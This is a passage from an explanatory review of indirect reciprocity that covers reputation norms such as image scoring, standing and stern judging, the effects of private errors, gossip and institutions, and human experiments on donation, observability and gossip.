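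Forgiveness works better with a simpler norm. Schmid's thesis proposes "generous scoring", in which players who helped last time are good and those who refused are sometimes forgiven, and proves that this can be an equilibrium even against much more sophisticated strategies. A simplified calculation shows how it avoids the problem with image scoring, where donors have no reason to discriminate. Suppose everyone sees every act correctly and forgives a refusal with probability g. Refusing saves c but loses b × (1 − g) on average the next time the player needs help. If b = 5, c = 1 and g = 0.8, both amounts are 1, so a donor loses nothing by refusing someone with a bad score. But every other strategy earns just as much, so players have no positive reason to keep discriminating.

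Another approach gives each observation less weight. In the graded system of Schmid and colleagues, observers keep a score from −5 to 5 for every player. They judge each act by one of the leading eight norms, then add a point to the player's score or subtract one. Anyone with a score of at least zero counts as good. A player with the top score stays good even if an observer misreads five acts of help in a row.

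With the same population size, payoffs and 5% error rate as before, L1, L2 and L7 each made up more than 80% of the population, and cooperation was close to 90%. Cooperation was still about 85% when players misread one act in ten. L8, which had produced no cooperation before, now produced a substantial amount. The other four norms still lost to defectors, and stern judging again produced no cooperation.

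Schmid and colleagues conclude that successful norms must not be "gullible", meaning that a bad donor should never become good by refusing a bad recipient. This requirement excludes simple standing and stern judging. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient must still stay good, so observers have to know the donor's previous reputation, which no second-order norm takes into account. That information seemed unnecessary when reputations were public, but it becomes useful when opinions are private.

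Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of levels. Long scales protect good reputations against mistakes, but they also let a player who starts refusing to help keep receiving help for longer. Moving from two levels to three reduced L2's share from 89% to 46%.

Observers can also wait to judge someone until they have seen more than one act. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) studied players who combine several observations of the same person and tolerate some bad acts. They summarize the successful rule as "look twice, forgive once". An observer who sees two acts judges a player bad only if both look bad. If observers misread 5% of acts and judge only whether the donor helped, someone who always helps looks bad 5% of the time after one observation but only 0.25% of the time after two. However,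 someone who always refuses looks good almost 10% of the time after two observations, up from 5%.

This makes private opinions agree more often without anyone having to discuss them. But people must be able to observe others repeatedly, which Michel-Mata and colleagues think is realistic now that so much information about behaviour is available.

### Gossip and public institutions

Mistakes do much less damage if everyone shares the same opinions. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* considers public reputations that are assigned wrongly with probability μ. Stable cooperative norms exist if (1 − 2μ) × b > c. When b = 5 and c = 1, this holds for any error rate below 40%. With a 5% error rate, players still average 3.8 points under the best norms, compared with 4 without errors. Stern judging can therefore work at an error rate that would ruin it if opinions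 were private, because everyone acts on the same mistake.

The effect of a mistaken reputation also depends on whether it is too good or too bad. In the group games of Wei and colleagues, wrongly giving someone a bad reputation did about as much harm as accidentally failing to help, while wrongly giving out good reputations made defectors harder to identify.

Gossip can bring private opinions closer together. According to *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), Hilbe and colleagues had early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and raises cooperation. In 2024, Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin modelled two kinds of gossip in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*. Players either adopted the opinions of randomly chosen peers or consulted a single source. The two kinds were mathematically equivalent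 once the amount of gossip was adjusted, and enough of either could stabilise cooperation. Biased gossip could help or hurt cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

The earlier calculation for stern judging shows roughly how much gossip a group needs. Suppose observers misread 5% of acts, and gossip settles some of their disagreements each time everyone has had one turn as donor. If it settles a tenth of them, two observers disagree about 32% of the group in the long run. If it settles half, they disagree about 8%. Occasional gossip is therefore not enough, because new disagreements keep forming between conversations.

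A public institution can do the same job by publishing one verdict for everybody. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) studies an institution that combines the views of several observers and broadcasts the result, which players can follow instead of their own judgment. Combining views also removes some mistakes: if three observers each err 5% of the time and the institution follows the majority, it errs about 0.7% of the time. But the larger benefit comes from everyone using the same verdict, so the institution works only if people are willing to accept that verdict over what they saw themselves.

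In most real groups, reputations probably fall between fully public and fully private. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* cites recent work that treats both extremes as cases of one framework, which would let theorists ask how much agreement a norm needs.

### When helping pays for self-interested players

In the models above, players copy whatever has earned more. Zhu and colleagues instead asked what players would do if they reasoned ahead and cared only about their own points. As before, players alternate roles, no pair meets twice, and the discount factor γ is what a point in the next round is worth now.

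Zhu and colleagues use the one-deviation principle to check for an equilibrium. They only need to test whether, after any possible history, a player would gain by departing from the strategy once and then returning to it.

If there is a known last round, reasoning backwards from it leads everyone to refuse throughout, and public records make no difference.

In an endless game where no pair meets twice and only the recipient sees what the donor did, nobody the donor meets later can respond to that choice. The donor's future points are the same either way, so helping only loses c. This assumes that a refusal can't affect the donor indirectly. In a small community it might, because a recipient who gets no help could refuse the next person, who refuses someone else, until someone refuses the original donor. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that the threat of this chain reaction can sustain cooperation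 in a finite population. But an endless game in which no pair meets twice needs an unlimited supply of partners, so the chain would be very unlikely to reach the original donor.

Public records change the result. Suppose everyone helps until somebody refuses, after which everyone refuses forever. A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. The total value is

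−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets zero now and zero afterwards, so helping is at least as good when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. For b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. Continuing to help is worth about 18.4 points when γ = 0.9, but about −0.5 when γ = 0.1, so in that case the donor refuses. Players also have a reason to carry out the threat to refuse, because once everyone has started refusing, a player who helps loses c and gets nothing back.

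Zhu and colleagues reach the same threshold when the recipient announces to everyone what the donor did. Their proof uses a different strategy, in which donors help each person until any recipient reports that person for refusing, and then never help that person again. Recipients have no reason to lie, because their reports don't affect how others treat them.

However, the proof omits the case where a donor with a clean record meets a recipient with a bad one. Under the strategy, the donor should refuse, but the recipient would then report the refusal and the donor would never receive help again. The donor therefore does better to help if γ is above c/b. The same flaw undermines image scoring, and justified refusal can fix it here too. If players ignore reports from recipients with bad records, a donor can refuse them, save c and keep a clean record. In a large group where few players have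 bad records, helping is then an equilibrium at the threshold Zhu and colleagues give. But the players need to agree on how to interpret a report of refusal as well as on what happened.

Universal refusal remains an equilibrium even with public records or honest gossip. If everyone refuses regardless of a recipient's record, a donor who helps loses c and gains nothing, because the next donor will still refuse to help them. Cooperation can start only if enough players begin rewarding good reputations at about the same time. Suppose reputations depend only on a player's last act, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. Helping is then worthwhile if the chance that the next donor will reward it is at least 1/(0.9 × 5), or about 22%.

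## Laboratory tests of image scoring and standing in people

Researchers have mostly studied which assessment norms people use by having volunteers play the donation game for real money. In other experiments, participants read about a donor and rate what the donor did. Researchers can also compare the results with the behaviour of language models.

Image scoring and simple standing differ only in how they treat justified refusal, so most encounters can't be used to tell them apart. To distinguish them, an experiment needs some recipients who have refused to help a refuser, and donors who can know this.

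### Does a recipient's record matter at all?

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports the experiment with Swiss students mentioned earlier. The students played in eight groups of ten and were told that nobody could repay a donor directly. Each student was a donor six times and a recipient six times. Giving cost the donor 2 Swiss francs and brought the recipient 4. Before choosing whether to give, the donor saw every choice the recipient had made as a donor.

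In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher image scores on average than those who got nothing. If image scores made no difference to giving, at least seven groups would show this pattern only about 3.5% of the time. Students who rarely gave supported only players with very high scores.

Seinen and Schram ran a longer version of the experiment in *Social Status and Group Norms* (working paper 2001, journal article 2006). Donors saw the recipient's last six decisions, except in a control treatment. Many donors responded to the recipient's record, but a substantial number also considered their own, which suggests that they were looking after their reputations.

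The same people met repeatedly in this experiment, though the experimenters led them to believe that the group was twice its real size to make a second meeting seem unlikely. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) point out in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* that some of the helping could therefore be direct reciprocity, depending on what the players believed about meeting again.

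*Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009) reports that donors in these two experiments helped between 50% and 85% of the time. People clearly reward a good record, but the records listed only whether the recipient had helped, so the results fit image scoring and standing equally well.

### Helping without a reputation to protect

A donor who helps someone with a good record may be rewarding that person, or may just want to look good to the next donor. *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) describes a way to separate the two motives.

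In this experiment, 80 students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16. A donor who helped gave up 6 points, and the recipient gained 15. A player's score was the number of times they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Each player's score was public, so that donors could see it, for half of the rounds and private for the other half. Everyone knew this in advance. A donor with a private score had nothing to gain from helping, but could still see the scores of recipients whose scores were public.

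Donors helped recipients with public scores 74% of the time when the donors' own scores were public, but only 37% when they were private. So about half of the helping depended on having a reputation to protect. In all five sessions, donors with private scores still helped more often when the recipient's score was higher, which Engelmann and Fischbacher call pure indirect reciprocity. Some of these donors may have wanted to impress the experimenter, who could see what they did, but they still based their choices on the recipient's record.

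When both scores were private, donors helped 32% of the time, even though they knew nothing about the recipient and had no reputation to build. Bolton and colleagues found similar unexplained generosity in their control treatments, where 75% of donors helped when helping was cheap and 19% when it was expensive. A high rate of helping is therefore poor evidence of indirect reciprocity without a control group for comparison.

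The 80 students differed a great deal. Twenty never helped while their score was private but did so several times while it was public. Thirty-nine students, including eight of those 20, clearly helped more when the recipient had a better score. The other 12 of the 20 cared only about their own reputation.

The theorists Leimar and Hammerstein warned in 2001 that this last type of player, who helps only to keep up their own score, could take over a population of image scorers. In Zurich, strongly strategic players who did not reward good records earned 1.23 times the session average, while players who rewarded good records but were not strongly strategic earned 0.69 times the average. If people copied whichever strategy earned more, as they do in the models, helping the deserving would soon disappear from this group.

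Donors with public scores were also less selective than donors with private ones. This fits the objection that image scoring gives donors no reason to discriminate, but the objection was weaker in practice than in theory, because a donor could refuse one recipient in five and earn more than by always helping. A public score of four out of five was the most profitable, earning 2.42 points per round, against 1.92 for a perfect score and zero for never helping. Many players seem to have noticed, since they helped more when their score fell below four and less when it rose above it.

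### Refusing a player who never gives

In 2001, Manfred Milinski and three colleagues ran the first experiment that directly compared image scoring with standing. They secretly instructed one player in each group always to refuse to help. Milinski describes the experiment in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*.

Where most people help, justified refusals are rare, and there may be too few to study. The planted player solved this problem by never giving, so everyone soon had a good reason to refuse somebody. Followers of either norm should refuse the planted player, but image scorers should hold that refusal against others, while people who follow standing should not.

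Twenty-three groups, each with six real participants and one planted player, played 16 rounds. Participants in 12 groups received first-order and second-order information about the recipient, while those in the other 11 received only first-order information.

The other players penalised people who had refused the planted player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. Those who had refused the planted player also refused others less often than usual, as if to repair their reputations. They would not have needed to do this if they had expected everyone else to excuse them.

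The extra information made no obvious difference. Milinski thinks this is because all the participants had watched every interaction, so the display told them little new. If so, comparing the two sets of groups is a weak test of second-order information. The main result doesn't depend on that comparison, because participants had seen who refused the planted player and counted the refusals against those players anyway.

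### Adding one step of history

Bolton and colleagues varied what donors knew about recipients in an experiment with 192 students at Penn State University. The students played 14 rounds, and no pair met more than once. Helping gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Donors saw either nothing about the recipient, the recipient's last decision, or that decision together with the last decision of the person it affected. In the third case, a donor might learn that the recipient had refused to help someone who had just helped another person.

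When helping was expensive, more information led to more helping. The two sessions with second-order information had the most helping, followed by the two with first-order information and then the two with none. This exact order would occur by chance 1 time in 90. When helping was cheap, second-order information again produced the most helping, but first-order information produced no more helping than no information.

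The table gives the share of donors who helped each type of recipient when second-order information was available.

| What the recipient had last done | Helped when it cost $0.25 | Helped when it cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a helper | 91% | 66% |
| Helped a refuser | 80% | 49% |
| Refused a refuser | 75% | 32% |
| Refused a helper | 50% | 29% |

None of the norms predicts this pattern. Under image scoring, the first two rows would be equal, and so would the last two. Under simple standing, the first three would be equal. Stern judging predicts that people who refused a refuser would do better than people who helped one, but they did worse at both cost levels. People seem to have judged recipients mostly by what they did and partly by whom they did it to.

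The evidence for that adjustment is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The difference between the first two rows falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.08 and 0.06). The difference between the last two rows, which distinguishes standing from image scoring, is further from significance (p = 0.15 and 0.41). When helping was expensive, recipients who had refused with justification were helped only three percentage points more often than those who had refused without it.

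It is also unclear why second-order information increased helping. Compared with first-order information, it raised the rate of help for recipients who had helped from 69% to 90% at the low cost and from 43% to 60% at the high cost, but hardly changed the rate for those who had refused. Even recipients who had helped a refuser were helped more often than the average helper had been when donors saw only first-order information. They should have been helped less often if donors had used the new information only to tell good helpers from bad ones. Each treatment had only two sessions, so some of the increase may be due to who happened to take part.

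This probably explains why later researchers disagree about what Bolton and colleagues found. Milinski cites the experiment as agreeing with the 2001 result, because donors gave little credit for justified refusal. Others cite it as evidence that second-order information promotes cooperation, because donors helped more often overall.

(Donors were also influenced by their own luck. They helped 71% of the time if somebody had helped them in their last turn as recipient, and 33% if not. That is upstream reciprocity.)

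### Letting people ask for the reasons

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided what donors would see. Ule and colleagues let donors choose. Their 140 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A donor always saw the recipient's last three actions and, for a small fee, could also see what the recipient knew when choosing those actions.

Helping cost the donor 200 units and gave the recipient 250. Donors could also pay 50 units to "hurt" the recipient. In one treatment this took 250 units from the recipient, and in the other it had no effect.

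Ule and colleagues then looked for the strategy that best matched each person's choices, and could classify 128 people. About 47% used some form of image scoring, and 25% used some form of standing. Most of the others always refused, always helped, or helped only when they needed to improve their own record.

Following standing brought no financial advantage. Among people who never used the option to hurt, those who followed image scoring averaged slightly more per round than those who followed standing, both where hurting was harmless (14.3 against 11.3 units) and where it was harmful (14.8 against 13.8). In the harmless treatment, people who always refused earned more than either group, at 23.7. This is partly because helping cost 200 and gave a benefit of 250, so c/b was 0.8. By the condition from the basic theory, refusing then pays unless donors recognise and turn away a refuser at least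 80% of the time.

Harmful punishment reduced earnings to 6.2 for people who always refused to help. Donors used it in only 3.4% of their decisions, but mostly against the right people.

Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, kept the same costs, benefits and number of rounds but removed the option to hurt. The 160 participants played in 16 groups. Donors again saw the recipient's last three decisions. In all but four groups, they could also click on one of these decisions to see the record the recipient had seen when making it. This was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

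Donors looked up second-order information before about a third of their decisions in the groups that offered it, though less often when they had to pay. Most requests were about refusals (62.5% when the information was free and 87.5% when it cost 5 points). Donors also asked more often about recipients with mixed records, so they seem to have used the information as a tie-breaker.

What donors learned had a large effect on whether they helped. Swakman and colleagues estimated that when a donor clicked on a refusal, the odds of the donor helping were about 16 times higher if the person refused had a record of three refusals than if that person had a record of three helpful acts. When the donor clicked on an act of help, the same difference in records changed the odds by a factor of less than three. The result for refusals is much stronger evidence that people excuse justified refusals than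 Bolton and colleagues had found.

Even so, the most common strategy was to look only at what the recipient had done. People who used it helped 81% of recipients who had helped three times and 4% of those who had refused three times. A substantial minority consistently responded to second-order information as well. All but one of them responded to the reasons for refusals, as standing requires, and the other rewarded people for helping those who deserved it, which is closer to stern judging.

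These proportions are approximate. Swakman and colleagues tested for the use of second-order information only in participants who had asked for it at least five times about the same kind of decision. Participants who asked for it less often, perhaps because most recipients had clear records, could be classified as considering only what the recipient did.

Access to second-order information did not reliably increase cooperation. Donors helped 60% of the time when it was free, 51% when it cost 5 points, and 48% when it was unavailable, but the groups varied too much for these differences to be statistically significant. Helping held up better over time when the information was free than in the other two conditions, where it declined.

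### Asking for judgments instead of donations

Donations measure an assessment norm only indirectly, because the donor's action rule also affects them. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, measured judgments directly. They recruited 600 people in Japan, 200 for each of three scenarios. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In the second, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice. The third describes a donation game in which the recipient has given either five times out of five or not at all.

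Participants rated the person who agreed or refused to help on a scale from 3 to 15. In both everyday scenarios, the median rating was 13 for helping a good person, 12 for helping a bad one, 6 for refusing a good one, and 9, the midpoint of the scale, for refusing a bad one.

The ratings formed a single peak in the centre, so this middling result was not an average of two camps, with image scorers giving low ratings and followers of standing giving high ones. Most people seem to have had no strong opinion of a justified refusal, although it's unclear from the ratings whether they were withholding judgment or didn't know what to think.

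The difference was smaller in the donation game, where refusing a bad recipient again got a 9 but refusing a good one got an 8. In the everyday scenarios, the bad recipient was also selfish at work or spoke ill of people behind their backs, which gave participants more reason to sympathise with a refusal than a record of five decisions would.

A rating of "neither good nor bad" could mean that the donor's reputation becomes neutral or that it stays the same. The 2020 scenarios couldn't distinguish these possibilities because they described only the recipient's reputation. The scenarios in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025) described the donor's reputation too. The study collected 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the night-shift story, in which each character had a good reputation, a bad one, or none.

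Helping moved the donor up one level, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good, whoever the recipient was. Refusing moved the donor down one level, unless the recipient was bad, in which case the donor's reputation did not change.

This norm is very close to Sugden's original version of standing and resembles L1, one of the leading eight norms that did well when observers kept graded scores. In the 2025 study's simulations, with public reputations and no mistaken judgments, the norm could support almost complete cooperation. But when errors and new strategies arose at certain rates, the population settled on helping only people with neutral reputations, and cooperation stayed at about one third.

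In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) collected judgments and intentions from 604 people in Japan. They split participants into two groups by which of two painters they preferred, then asked them to rate 16 donors from 0 to 100. The recipients had given in either all or none of their last five rounds.

Donors who refused a good recipient got about 16 points less than donors who refused a bad one. Donors who helped a good recipient got about 4 points more than donors who helped a bad one. Tateishi and Imada had expected people to pay more attention to second-order information when judging members of their own group, but this was true only for judgments of donors who helped.

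Participants also said whether they would give to each donor themselves. They were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, even though they had rated the first person much lower. Tateishi and Imada suggest that people may dislike recipients who seem excessively generous, but say they have no clear explanation. No money was at stake, so the answers may not reflect what people would do in a real game. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people help those they judge favourably.

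### Why the experiments disagree

Milinski's explanation is that standing requires people to know and remember too much. To decide whether Ana's refusal of Ben was justified, an observer must know whether Ben was in good standing. If Ben had recently refused Cara, the observer must also know about Cara, and so on back through the history of the group. A single missing fact can make it impossible to judge Ana's refusal. An image score is still informative when some facts are missing. Someone who has helped 20 times and refused five times has a score of 15, and an observer who missed a few of those decisions will still see a helpful person. Scoring may therefore be the better norm for real people, even if standing would be better for observers who know everything.

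At first sight, the experiments fit this explanation. Participants in 2001 had to follow six other players for 16 rounds while making their own decisions, and they behaved like image scorers. Swakman and colleagues showed donors all the information they needed on screen, and many donors excused justified refusals. Participants in the rating studies had nothing to remember, and nearly all of these studies found that second-order information mattered.

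But the 2001 experiment itself fits the memory explanation less well, because displaying second-order information should have relieved the burden on memory and had no obvious effect. If it had no effect because participants already remembered what they had seen, then memory did not stop them from using standing. None of these experiments varied the load on memory while keeping everything else the same. Tateishi and Imada, who also think that cognitive load may matter, acknowledge that they have no sound basis for attributing the difference to it.

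How donors got the information may matter as much as how much they got. Bolton and colleagues showed donors one earlier decision by the recipient's partner, which is weak evidence of that partner's character. Swakman and colleagues showed three, the same three the recipient had seen, so a donor could work out what the recipient was probably thinking. These donors also saw the information only if they asked for it. The large effect therefore comes from people who were curious about a particular refusal, and it would probably be smaller if every donor saw the information without asking.

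Rating people also differs from donating to them, because a rater can give a neutral score to someone who had good reason to refuse help, while a donor has to help or refuse. Two donors who both feel neutral about a recipient may choose differently, and a researcher might then classify one as a follower of standing and the other as an image scorer. This forced choice could explain some of the variation in the donation experiments.

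### What people seem to do

The best-supported conclusion is that people judge a stranger mainly by what that person did. This holds in every experiment with real money that showed donors a record, although the effect was small when Bolton and colleagues gave donors only first-order information and helping cost little. It is also the strongest argument for image scoring, because a single number is easy to track and most donors who pay attention to a recipient's record use little else.

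There is good but less consistent evidence that some people also care about whom a stranger refused to help. The evidence for standing comes mostly from Swakman and colleagues, whose participants sometimes paid to learn why a recipient had refused and then acted on the answer. Image scorers would have no use for that information. Ule and colleagues found that about a quarter of the participants they could classify also cared about whom a stranger had refused. Rating studies support standing too, since people judge a refusal much less harshly when the person who was refused deserved it.

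However, people usually excuse justified refusal without praising it. Tateishi and Imada describe an earlier study by Rie Mashima and Nobuyuki Takahashi in which people rated it positively, but both studies led by Yamamoto found a neutral response, and Tateishi and Imada got a similar result. A norm in which helping improves a reputation, refusing damages it, and refusing a bad person leaves it unchanged fits these ratings better than image scoring or simple standing. It is less certain that this norm also describes how people spend their money, because participants in the rating studies did not have to spend any.

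Stern judging has the least support, although it does very well in models with public reputations. Raters approved of helping bad people almost as much as helping good ones, and Swakman and colleagues found only one participant who consistently cared whether the person helped deserved it.

These findings come from a narrow range of people. The donation experiments relied mainly on university students in Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States, and the three recent rating studies on Japanese adults recruited online. Yamamoto and colleagues warn that the neutral response to justified refusal may partly reflect Japanese culture.

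## Experiments with people on observability and gossip

In most of the donation experiments above, researchers showed donors the recipient's true record. Outside a laboratory, people have to see what someone did or hear about it. Some experimenters therefore vary who can see a person's actions, and others vary how that information spreads.

Such experiments can measure two motives that Engelmann and Fischbacher separated in Zurich, concern for one's own reputation and willingness to act on someone else's. Indirect reciprocity needs both motives. Bshary and Raihani (2017) argue in *Helping in humans and other animals* that concern for reputation is not enough to demonstrate indirect reciprocity, because others must also voluntarily reward people with good reputations.

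### When the neighbours can see

An electricity company in California wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when demand peaked. This helps prevent blackouts for everyone but inconveniences those who volunteer. In *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2013, reprinted 2014), Yoeli, Rand and colleagues invited 1,408 residents to join by signing a sheet near their homes, usually beside the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, while others asked only for a code, so neighbours couldn't tell who had signed.

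On the coded sheets, 3.0% of residents signed up, and on the named sheets 8.8% did. The company had previously offered $25 for joining, which raised participation by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. (The reprint puts the effect of the named sheets at nearly seven times that of the payment, while the original abstract says "over four times", so the comparison with money is less certain than the near-tripling.)

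Names raised participation most where people had the most reason to care what their neighbours thought. Participation rose from 2.4% to 9.9% among owners, but only from 4.5% to 5.9% among renters, who move more often. It rose from 4.8% to 11.4% in apartment buildings, but only from 2.4% to 3.8% in houses. Owners and renters differ in many other ways, but the pattern became stronger when Yoeli and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, language, missed payments and past electricity use.

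Another of their tests is less convincing. A further 1,005 residents got letters that didn't mention the public benefit. Among them, 6.1% signed the coded sheets and 8.6% the named ones. Yoeli and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that being seen matters mainly when people think of the act as a contribution to the public good. However, the gap shrank because more people signed the coded sheets, while about the same share signed the named sheets with either letter.

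This experiment shows only that residents cared about their own reputations. Nobody recorded whether residents treated neighbours better for having signed, and if they did, it could have been direct reciprocity, since neighbours meet again. Observability may also do little for cooperation where nobody acts on what they see. Yoeli and colleagues describe a laboratory game in which making contributions visible led to high cooperation in the United States but not among Romanian students, who did not penalise bad behaviour.

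A near-tripling is also unusually large. *Does observability affect prosociality?*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), found that being observed had a small positive effect overall. The effect was slightly weaker when experimenters only hinted at an audience, such as by having people finish sentences that put them in a public frame of mind. An earlier meta-analysis found no overall effect from pictures of watching eyes.

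### The threat of gossip

People may also behave better if they expect others to find out later what they did. Piazza and Bering (2008), in *Concerns about reputation via gossip promote generous allocations in an economic game*, asked participants to divide money between themselves and an anonymous recipient. Half the participants were told that the recipient would discuss their decision with somebody else, and this threat of gossip made them more generous. The recipient had no decision to make, so the result again shows only that people care about their own reputation.

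Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared gossip with costly punishment among 265 Americans recruited online. In each of four rounds, participants joined a new group of four, received 10 points each, and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally. Some sessions let participants send free notes about group members to those members' next partners, some let them pay one point to take three from another member, and others allowed both or neither.

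Participants contributed an average of 7.4 points per round when gossip was possible and 6.4 when it was not, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.051). Punishment made less difference overall, with averages of 7.2 points with it and 6.6 without, though it seemed to help in the last two rounds.

Earnings differed more clearly. Over the four rounds, participants earned 64 points with gossip and 56 without it, but 55 with punishment and 65 without it. The differences Wu and colleagues report imply that adding gossip raised earnings by about 13 points where people could punish, but by only about 3 where they could not. Most of the gain from gossip therefore came from limiting the losses from punishment, which people used less when they could gossip instead.

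Participants then played a trust game without gossip or punishment. In this game, an investor sends points to a responder, the experimenters triple them, and the responder decides how many to return. Investors from the gossip sessions still sent more (7.9 points out of 10, against 6.4), and responders from those sessions returned more (40% against 32%). Since they no longer had gossip to fear, perhaps these participants had come to expect better of other people. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the ability to communicate might by itself explain the benefits of gossip. Some participants used their notes to tell readers what counted as acceptable, such as one who called a person who gave half "probably kind of a jerk".

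The results mainly show that people cared about their own reputations. Wu and colleagues do not report how readers responded to the notes, and readers could not easily have rewarded someone with a good reputation, because every contribution benefited the whole group equally.

### Gossip in place of the record

Experimenters can test whether people act on gossip by showing it to donors who must decide whether to help the person it describes. Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, describes a 2007 experiment with 126 students in Germany and Austria, who played in groups of nine. Helping cost the donor €1.25 and gave the recipient €2. For the first six rounds, donors saw recipients' records. Each student then read another player's record and wrote a comment about it of up to 50 characters. In later rounds, donors sometimes saw a comment instead of a record.

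Students wrote more positive comments about players who had helped more, and donors helped more after reading comments they considered positive. Sommerfeld concludes that gossip transmits reputations successfully, but much of the information was lost. Writers' ratings of their own comments explained only about 10% of the variation in readers' ratings of them. Donors who saw a record were about 9 percentage points more likely to help for each additional time the recipient had helped. For donors who saw only a comment, the increase was about 2 points and not statistically significant.

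In other rounds, donors saw a full record of six decisions together with a comment that the experimenters had secretly written, such as "generous player!" or "nasty miser". Donors had read in the instructions that the comment described the decisions on the screen, so it gave them no new facts, and Sommerfeld expected them to ignore it. But they helped 75% of the time when the comment was positive and 50% when it was negative, compared with 62% when they saw a record alone.

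This is strong evidence that people act on another's reputation, and that the reputation can include somebody else's opinion as well as the facts. Such deference could bring private opinions closer together, as gossip does in the models, but it also gives liars an opportunity. (The experiment doesn't show how much donors cared about their own reputations, because it did not compare visible decisions with hidden ones.)

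What donors read about the author of a comment had no detectable effect on them. Sommerfeld suggests that donors may have found this information too much to keep in mind, or may not have expected generous players to be more honest. The second explanation seems reasonable here because nobody gained by lying, so stingy players' comments were as reliable as anyone else's.

### Several comments at once

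People usually hear about someone from more than one source. In *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) repeated the game with 132 students in groups of 12. Each donor unknowingly met the same recipient three times, and saw the recipient's record, one comment, or three comments by different players. The table shows how often donors helped, as estimated from straight lines fitted to the results.

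| What the donor saw | Recipient had helped once in six rounds | Recipient had helped six times |
|---|---|---|
| The record | 37% | 80% |
| One comment | 26% | 75% |
| Three comments | 16% | 84% |

Donors seem to have directed help towards helpers even better when they saw three comments than when they saw the record. Sommerfeld and colleagues suggest that following other people's judgments may be easier than forming one's own. They report that the recipient's conduct explained 98% of the variation in helping with three comments, against 46% with the record. But each figure comes from only six group averages, so it is weak evidence of how predictable individual donors were.

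The experimenters also planted comments that disagreed with each other. Donors helped 32% of the time after two negative comments and one positive one, 47% after one of each, and 71% after two positive comments and one negative one. A single false comment therefore has a limited effect if most of the others are accurate. Donors who read three negative comments from real players still helped about half the time. Few donors saw three such comments, so the result may be due to chance, but Sommerfeld and colleagues think people may be reluctant to believe anyone is that bad.

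The last part of the experiment, a trust game in which students' decisions stayed secret, also concerned acting on another's reputation. Students sent more money to people whom the comments praised, although the comments explained only about 6% of the variation. The senders may have acted as much out of self-interest as to reward good conduct, because people who had helped more in the earlier rounds did return a larger share.

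### When gossips have a reason to lie

According to *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, explanations that link gossip to cooperation depend on gossip containing real information. Peters and Fonseca, in *Truth, Lies and Gossip*, tested what happens when people gain by misleading each other. Their 320 participants, in groups of 16, played 20 rounds of a trust game in which investors could send up to 10 tokens to "agents". After each round, the investor told the agent's next investor how many tokens the agent had returned. In half the groups, investors belonged to two teams, and the team that earned more won a bonus.

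About 26% of all messages were false. Investors lied in 43% of their messages to rivals and 20% of those to teammates. Without competition they lied in about 20% of messages, even though they had nothing to gain. Some of these lies may have been well meant. Investors said they had made bad agents sound worse to protect the next investor, or good agents sound better to reward them. Those who praised a bad agent or condemned a good one said they wanted to harm the reader.

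Investors gave less weight to gossip when they knew that the sender had a motive to deceive them. Without competition, a message saying that an agent had returned half of the tokens, instead of none, led the next investor to send 5.2 more tokens. With competition, the same message led the investor to send 3.4 more if it came from a teammate and 1.7 more if it came from a rival. Competition therefore also seems to have reduced the influence of teammates' messages, although teammates lied no more often than investors in the groups without competition.

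Despite this, agents in the competitive groups returned almost as much as the others (34% against 37%), and investors trusted them about as much. Peters and Fonseca conclude that gossip can support cooperation even when people lie. That conclusion is safe only when the people being discussed don't know about the lies. Agents never saw the messages and did not know that investors were competing, so they had no reason to think a good reputation had become less valuable. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, gossip produced less cooperation when messages often described the wrong person and everyone knew it.

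The experiment gives evidence of both kinds of behaviour. Investors acted on agents' reputations, and agents said they had worried about what the next investor would think of them. But unlike a donor in the donation game, an investor who trusts a reputable agent expects to profit.

### Asking strangers for a favour

Van Apeldoorn and Schram ran a field experiment on a website whose 5.5 million members provided one another with a free service when travelling. The eight profiles in the experiment each had ten references with matching praise. On four profiles, people the member had supposedly helped called the member "a very good [provider]". On the other four, friends called the member "a very good person".

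Members agreed to 28.1% of the 96 requests from profiles with a history of helping, and 12.9% of the 93 requests from profiles without one. The difference appeared for Dutch men, Dutch women and Israeli men, but not for Israeli women, whose requests succeeded slightly more often without a history of helping. Each profile showed a different real person, so the photographs may have influenced some answers. The site's webmaster deleted all eight profiles within a week, which ended the experiment early.

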